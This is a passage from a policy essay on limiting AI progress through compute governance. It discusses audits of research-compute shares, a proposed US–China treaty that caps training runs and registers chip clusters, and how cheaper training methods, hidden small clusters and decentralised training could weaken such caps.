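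A company under a binding cap would have reason to hide or relabel research, and Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown under that pressure. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. If this means 6 percent of the company's total compute, a developer that reports using 20 percent for capability work might use 26 percent, almost a third more than it reports. Audits with that error could distinguish a company at 20 percent from one at 66, but they couldn't enforce a reduction from 20 to 17 percent. The estimate is a forecast for a proposed system, and the first real audits could be less accurate.

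Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires of large developers. They want it moved later to a document where false statements bring serious penalties, such as a financial report. Executives who are liable for the figures would have a strong reason to check them.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier proposal that Dean and Larsen also worked on, avoids part of the classification problem. It would require a company to devote, for example, at least 70 percent of its compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research. Auditors wouldn't have to judge whether the safety research also improved capabilities. Instead, the company would have to publish nearly all of its code and results, which would make it harder to develop a secret advantage.

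Those minimums would leave 5 percent for everything else, compared with the 66 percent that goes to capability work in Dean and Larsen's example. The company would also have to use more than three times as much compute to serve customers, and it might have to lower its prices considerably to find enough demand. Lifland and colleagues spent about a week on their proposals and call them tentative. They want the government to adjust the percentages according to how fast capabilities rise in tests.

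They also offer an option that doesn't limit compute at all. A rule could bar companies from using a model for research until, say, nine months after it finished training. This would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. An auditor would need to know only which models the researchers were using and when each finished training.

### Control over the leaders

Regulators can measure a company's total compute even when its final training runs are small. An auditor who knows that a company has 500,000 chips can calculate that they provide 168 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the company's log accounts for only 150 million, the auditor knows that 18 million are missing, whether they were used for one huge run or 10,000 experiments.

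Limits on research compute may slow progress less than the percentages suggest, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the step before, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. A fixed limit on the share of compute used for research also has only a temporary effect. Cutting capability work from 66 to 20 percent of compute reduces it by a factor of 3.3, but if the company's total compute doubles every year, its research compute returns to the old amount after 21 months, or after 13 months if the total triples every year. To hold research down for longer, a government would have to keep lowering the permitted share or cap the absolute amount of research compute.

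The rules would also cover only companies that do a lot of their own research. A developer can do far less research if it copies published methods, starts from a downloaded model and trains it on the outputs of a leading developer's model. Unless the Legislature changes SB 53's definition of a frontier developer, the duty to report research compute would not apply to a large company whose training runs all stay below 10^26 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's training runs for its 2026 models stayed below that threshold.

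American company-based rules mostly can't reach Chinese developers, but slowing the leading American companies would probably slow Chinese ones too. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones. They learn by distilling American models, adopting methods that others have shown to work, reading published research and sometimes stealing secrets. If American companies took longer to produce new models and methods, Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on American research would use up part of the US lead but probably not all of it. That conclusion depends on rough estimates, which could be wrong by several months.

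Company-based rules can therefore make compute useful again for controlling how fast new abilities appear, as long as the companies developing those abilities do research on a very large scale. The rules can't stop an existing ability from spreading to developers too small to be covered. They would also fail at the frontier if a company reached it with a research budget well below $1 billion. DeepSeek is the most likely company to have done this, but the costs it published for V3 and R1 leave out earlier research and most of its experiments, so they don't show whether it has.

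## A proposed treaty that would cap training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would control chips worldwide and ban large training runs. The treaty is meant to cover both the small developers that rules for large companies leave out and the countries that national laws don't reach. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building AI that is far better than people at all cognitive tasks, which Scher and colleagues believe could cause human extinction. They accept that the political will for it doesn't exist today, but their draft is detailed enough to show what a worldwide cap on compute would involve.

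### What the draft bans and monitors

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned |
| Above 10^22 FLOP, up to the relevant ban | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

Before a monitored run, the government concerned would give the training code and data to a technical body set up by the treaty. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could exempt safe work, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, from the ban. Biologists would need such exemptions, because the largest versions of the biology models ESM3 and Evo 2 each took more than 10^24 FLOP to train.

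The cap is far below the 2026 frontier and would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and they wanted a margin in case training methods improve. Other proposals set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a cap: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

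People could keep running existing models, but could train them further only within limits. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran as fast as they did during V3's pretraining, so it might have just exceeded the threshold for the ban. Fine-tuning s1 took about 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which monitoring begins. The draft would therefore restrict large-scale reinforcement learning but not small distillation projects.

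### Registering and inspecting chips

The draft requires countries to register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries have 120 days to find these clusters and place them in declared facilities. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if their owners network them to work together. The owners keep their chips and can use them for permitted work.

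Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. Any plant where they couldn't do this would have to stop making AI chips, and countries outside the treaty normally couldn't buy any. This looks feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms make the specialised memory. China's growing domestic industry is the main complication.

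Inspectors at declared sites would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the reported work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can already recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. As a crude but dependable fallback, the draft requires the operator to switch off the chips if inspectors can't establish what they are doing.

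The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected secret sites in each country per year, with access within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion, and both countries could still use their intelligence services, but this veto is a serious weakness in an agreement between rivals. The draft also allows countries to sabotage or bomb a data centre as a last resort, so a mistaken suspicion could lead to an attack.

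### How better methods break a cap

A cap has no later test to correct a badly chosen threshold, as a filter does. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, says such a cap can work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and any model people can train below the cap is safe.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^25 FLOP when the treaty begins, and better methods reduce this to 5 × 10^23. A company could then legally train a model with that ability in a declared data centre while inspectors watched. The inspectors might notice the danger and order a pause, but the cap would no longer prevent the training. The remedy is to lower the cap, which the head of the technical body could do at once for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to the lower cap. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also proposes an international agency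 that could lower its compute limit as algorithms improve.

These adjustments might have to come quickly. DeepSeek used about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain V4.1-Flash. If the compute needed to reach the same abilities falls tenfold a year, then in about eight months developers could reach them with a training run below the treaty's cap.

Lowering the cap doesn't help when people can train the model on chips that nobody monitors. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, so a run of 10^22 FLOP takes

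10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days.

A run of 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times because they assume the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic at half their maximum speed.

| Compute needed for the ability | 16 H100s at Meta's speed | 16 H100s on Scher and colleagues' assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 2 years |
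| 10^23 FLOP, after a tenfold fall | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10^22 FLOP, after a hundredfold fall | 18 days | 7 days |

Few people would start a training run that takes five years, since their chips and methods would be obsolete before it finished, but many would start one that takes 18 days. If the compute needed for training fell tenfold, the treaty would have to require registration of any cluster larger than 1.6 H100s to keep the run at five years. After a hundredfold fall, the limit would be a sixth of one H100, which would cover powerful consumer graphics cards. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

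A failure would also be hard to reverse. Barnett notes that the parameters of the best downloadable models take up only about a terabyte, and that developers make many copies during ordinary training. A country that trained a dangerous model and then deleted every copy could not prove to a rival that it had done so.

### Clusters too small to find

The 16-chip limit is useful only if governments can find the clusters that exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first of these to become impractical as capable systems need less compute to train.

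A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. One with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the physical reasons why small data centres are hard to detect are convincing.

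At Meta's speed, 1,000 H100s could reach the treaty's cap of 10^24 operations in 29 days, even without any improvement in methods. Satellites would probably miss a cluster of that size.

Sales records can help. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but around a million might remain unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Their own timetable for registering chip clusters also runs past the 120 days that the treaty's text allows for all of them. They expect countries to register clusters of more than 1,000 chips within ten days and those of more than 100 within 100 days, but the smallest only in the second year.

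If the tracking of new chips works, hidden chips that break down won't be replaced, so their number will gradually fall. Better training methods could easily outweigh this loss. If half the hidden chips failed in a year while training became ten times as efficient, the remaining chips could achieve five times as much as the full stock could before.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers can also split a training run across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet.

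Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would draw around 800 megawatts, so inspectors could easily find it and would only have to add up the compute from all the sites. Dean Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional in 2024 that if a limit applies to what a customer can do at one data centre, an evader knows how small to make each part of a run. A shared register of large training jobs would make this kind of evasion harder.

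Training runs by communities have so far been small. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2025, around a thousandth of the compute used for the largest centralised models. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, was at the lower end of that range. It performed about as well as a conventionally trained model that used a similar amount of compute, so the method did not seem to waste much compute.

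One of the largest runs of 2026 produced Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* reports that about 20 participants, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained it on roughly 1.1 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives

C ≈ 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is no more than the largest runs of 2025.

Epoch AI found that internet-based runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest centralised runs. If both trends continued, the two would meet after about five and a half years. Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to meet this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips. Coordinating many sites also reduces performance, and going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute.

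This lag gives much less protection to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which is far below the frontier, than to a law aimed at the most capable models. Training Covenant-72B took almost half that much compute. The largest active network that Epoch AI found could perform 9 × 10^17 operations per second, enough to reach the cap in 13 days.

These projects recruit openly, however, and a secret network would have more trouble attracting participants and keeping them quiet. The registration rule would also cover most of the hardware these projects use now. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each of Covenant's participants had enough chips at one site to need registration. Networks of much smaller computers would be a greater problem. Barnett suggests stricter limits on the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but thinks a competent adversary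 might still avoid detection.

### Restricting research

Better methods can make a cap ineffective, so the draft also restricts the research that produces them. The restrictions cover research on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

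Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a model with the same ability could be trained under the treaty's cap in two years. If limits on research slowed the fall to a factor of 1.5 a year, that would take more than 11 years. A cap without research limits can therefore provide only a short delay, and Barnett thinks some such limits would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances, which would leave little time to lower the cap. They cite an estimate that the transformer by itself reduced the compute needed about sevenfold.

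The draft treaty would greatly restrict scientific freedom. It forbids people to conduct, fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Its definition of AI methods includes the selection of training data, so a university could break the rules by publishing a cleaner collection of text if the technical body decided that it made general-purpose models much cheaper to train. This would be true even if the same dataset could help people build a better translation tool.

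Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend these restrictions as unavoidable. They point to American nuclear secrecy law, which can treat weapons information as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates the right to free speech. Nuclear weapons design is also a narrow subject that few people need to know, whereas Scher and colleagues estimate that at least several million people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

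Checking compliance would be difficult too. The draft proposes interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. If a government moved many of these people into a secret programme, others would probably notice. A handful of people working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers would attract much less attention. Governments may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into classified laboratories, which would prevent even an honest government from reassuring its rivals.

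AI systems that do research themselves are an even greater problem. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance AI, so their draft treaty lets people keep running them. That judgement is out of date, given how much research AI agents already do at OpenAI and Anthropic. Interviews with researchers can't reveal what thousands of agents are working on. Inspectors would have to monitor how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting training and perhaps impossible. Inspectors also couldn't recall models that people have already downloaded.

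Agents still need chips to test their ideas. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.7 × 10^22 operations in a month, enough for many small experiments. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable improvements show their full advantage only at larger scale. A hidden group of agents could therefore make progress, though probably much more slowly than a company with a large data centre.

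### What chip controls can do when training is cheap

If further research cut the compute needed to train a frontier model to 10^24 FLOP, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could train the model in three days, and one with 100,000 could train it in seven hours. The larger data centre would benefit mainly from being able to run ten times as many experiments and agents and serve ten times as many customers, and would gain little from finishing that one training run sooner.

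Countries differ by even more than this. In the ownership data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, owners in China hold only about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or between 5 and 6 percent. The true share may be higher, because smuggled chips may leave no formal records.

A country with a twentieth of its rivals' computing power can run only a twentieth as many copies of the same AI agent. But Chinese developers have built strong models, such as V4.1-Flash, despite having fewer chips. A chip shortage limits how much research a developer can do and how many people it can serve more than it limits its ability to train a good model.

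Control over chips would give a treaty similar leverage. A government with 1,000 hidden H100s might train a forbidden model, but it couldn't run that model throughout its economy or assign a vast number of agents to develop a successor. Barnett notes that if dangerous uses of a model require a lot of inference compute, they may be possible only on clusters that inspectors already monitor. This protects against dangers that depend on scale, such as rapid automated research, but does little to stop one person who needs a few answers about a pathogen.

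Barnett recommends steps governments could take before they agree on any cap. They could find out where existing chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also use export controls to stop chipmaking equipment from spreading to more countries. These steps would all preserve some control over large-scale research and deployment even if the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP proved useless.

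Better monitoring hardware will take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chips able to measure and report their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Even if the compute needed for a given ability fell only threefold a year, it would fall about 400-fold by the earlier date. The chips would arrive too late to keep the abilities of 2026 out of small clusters, but governments could still use them to verify limits on the largest clusters.
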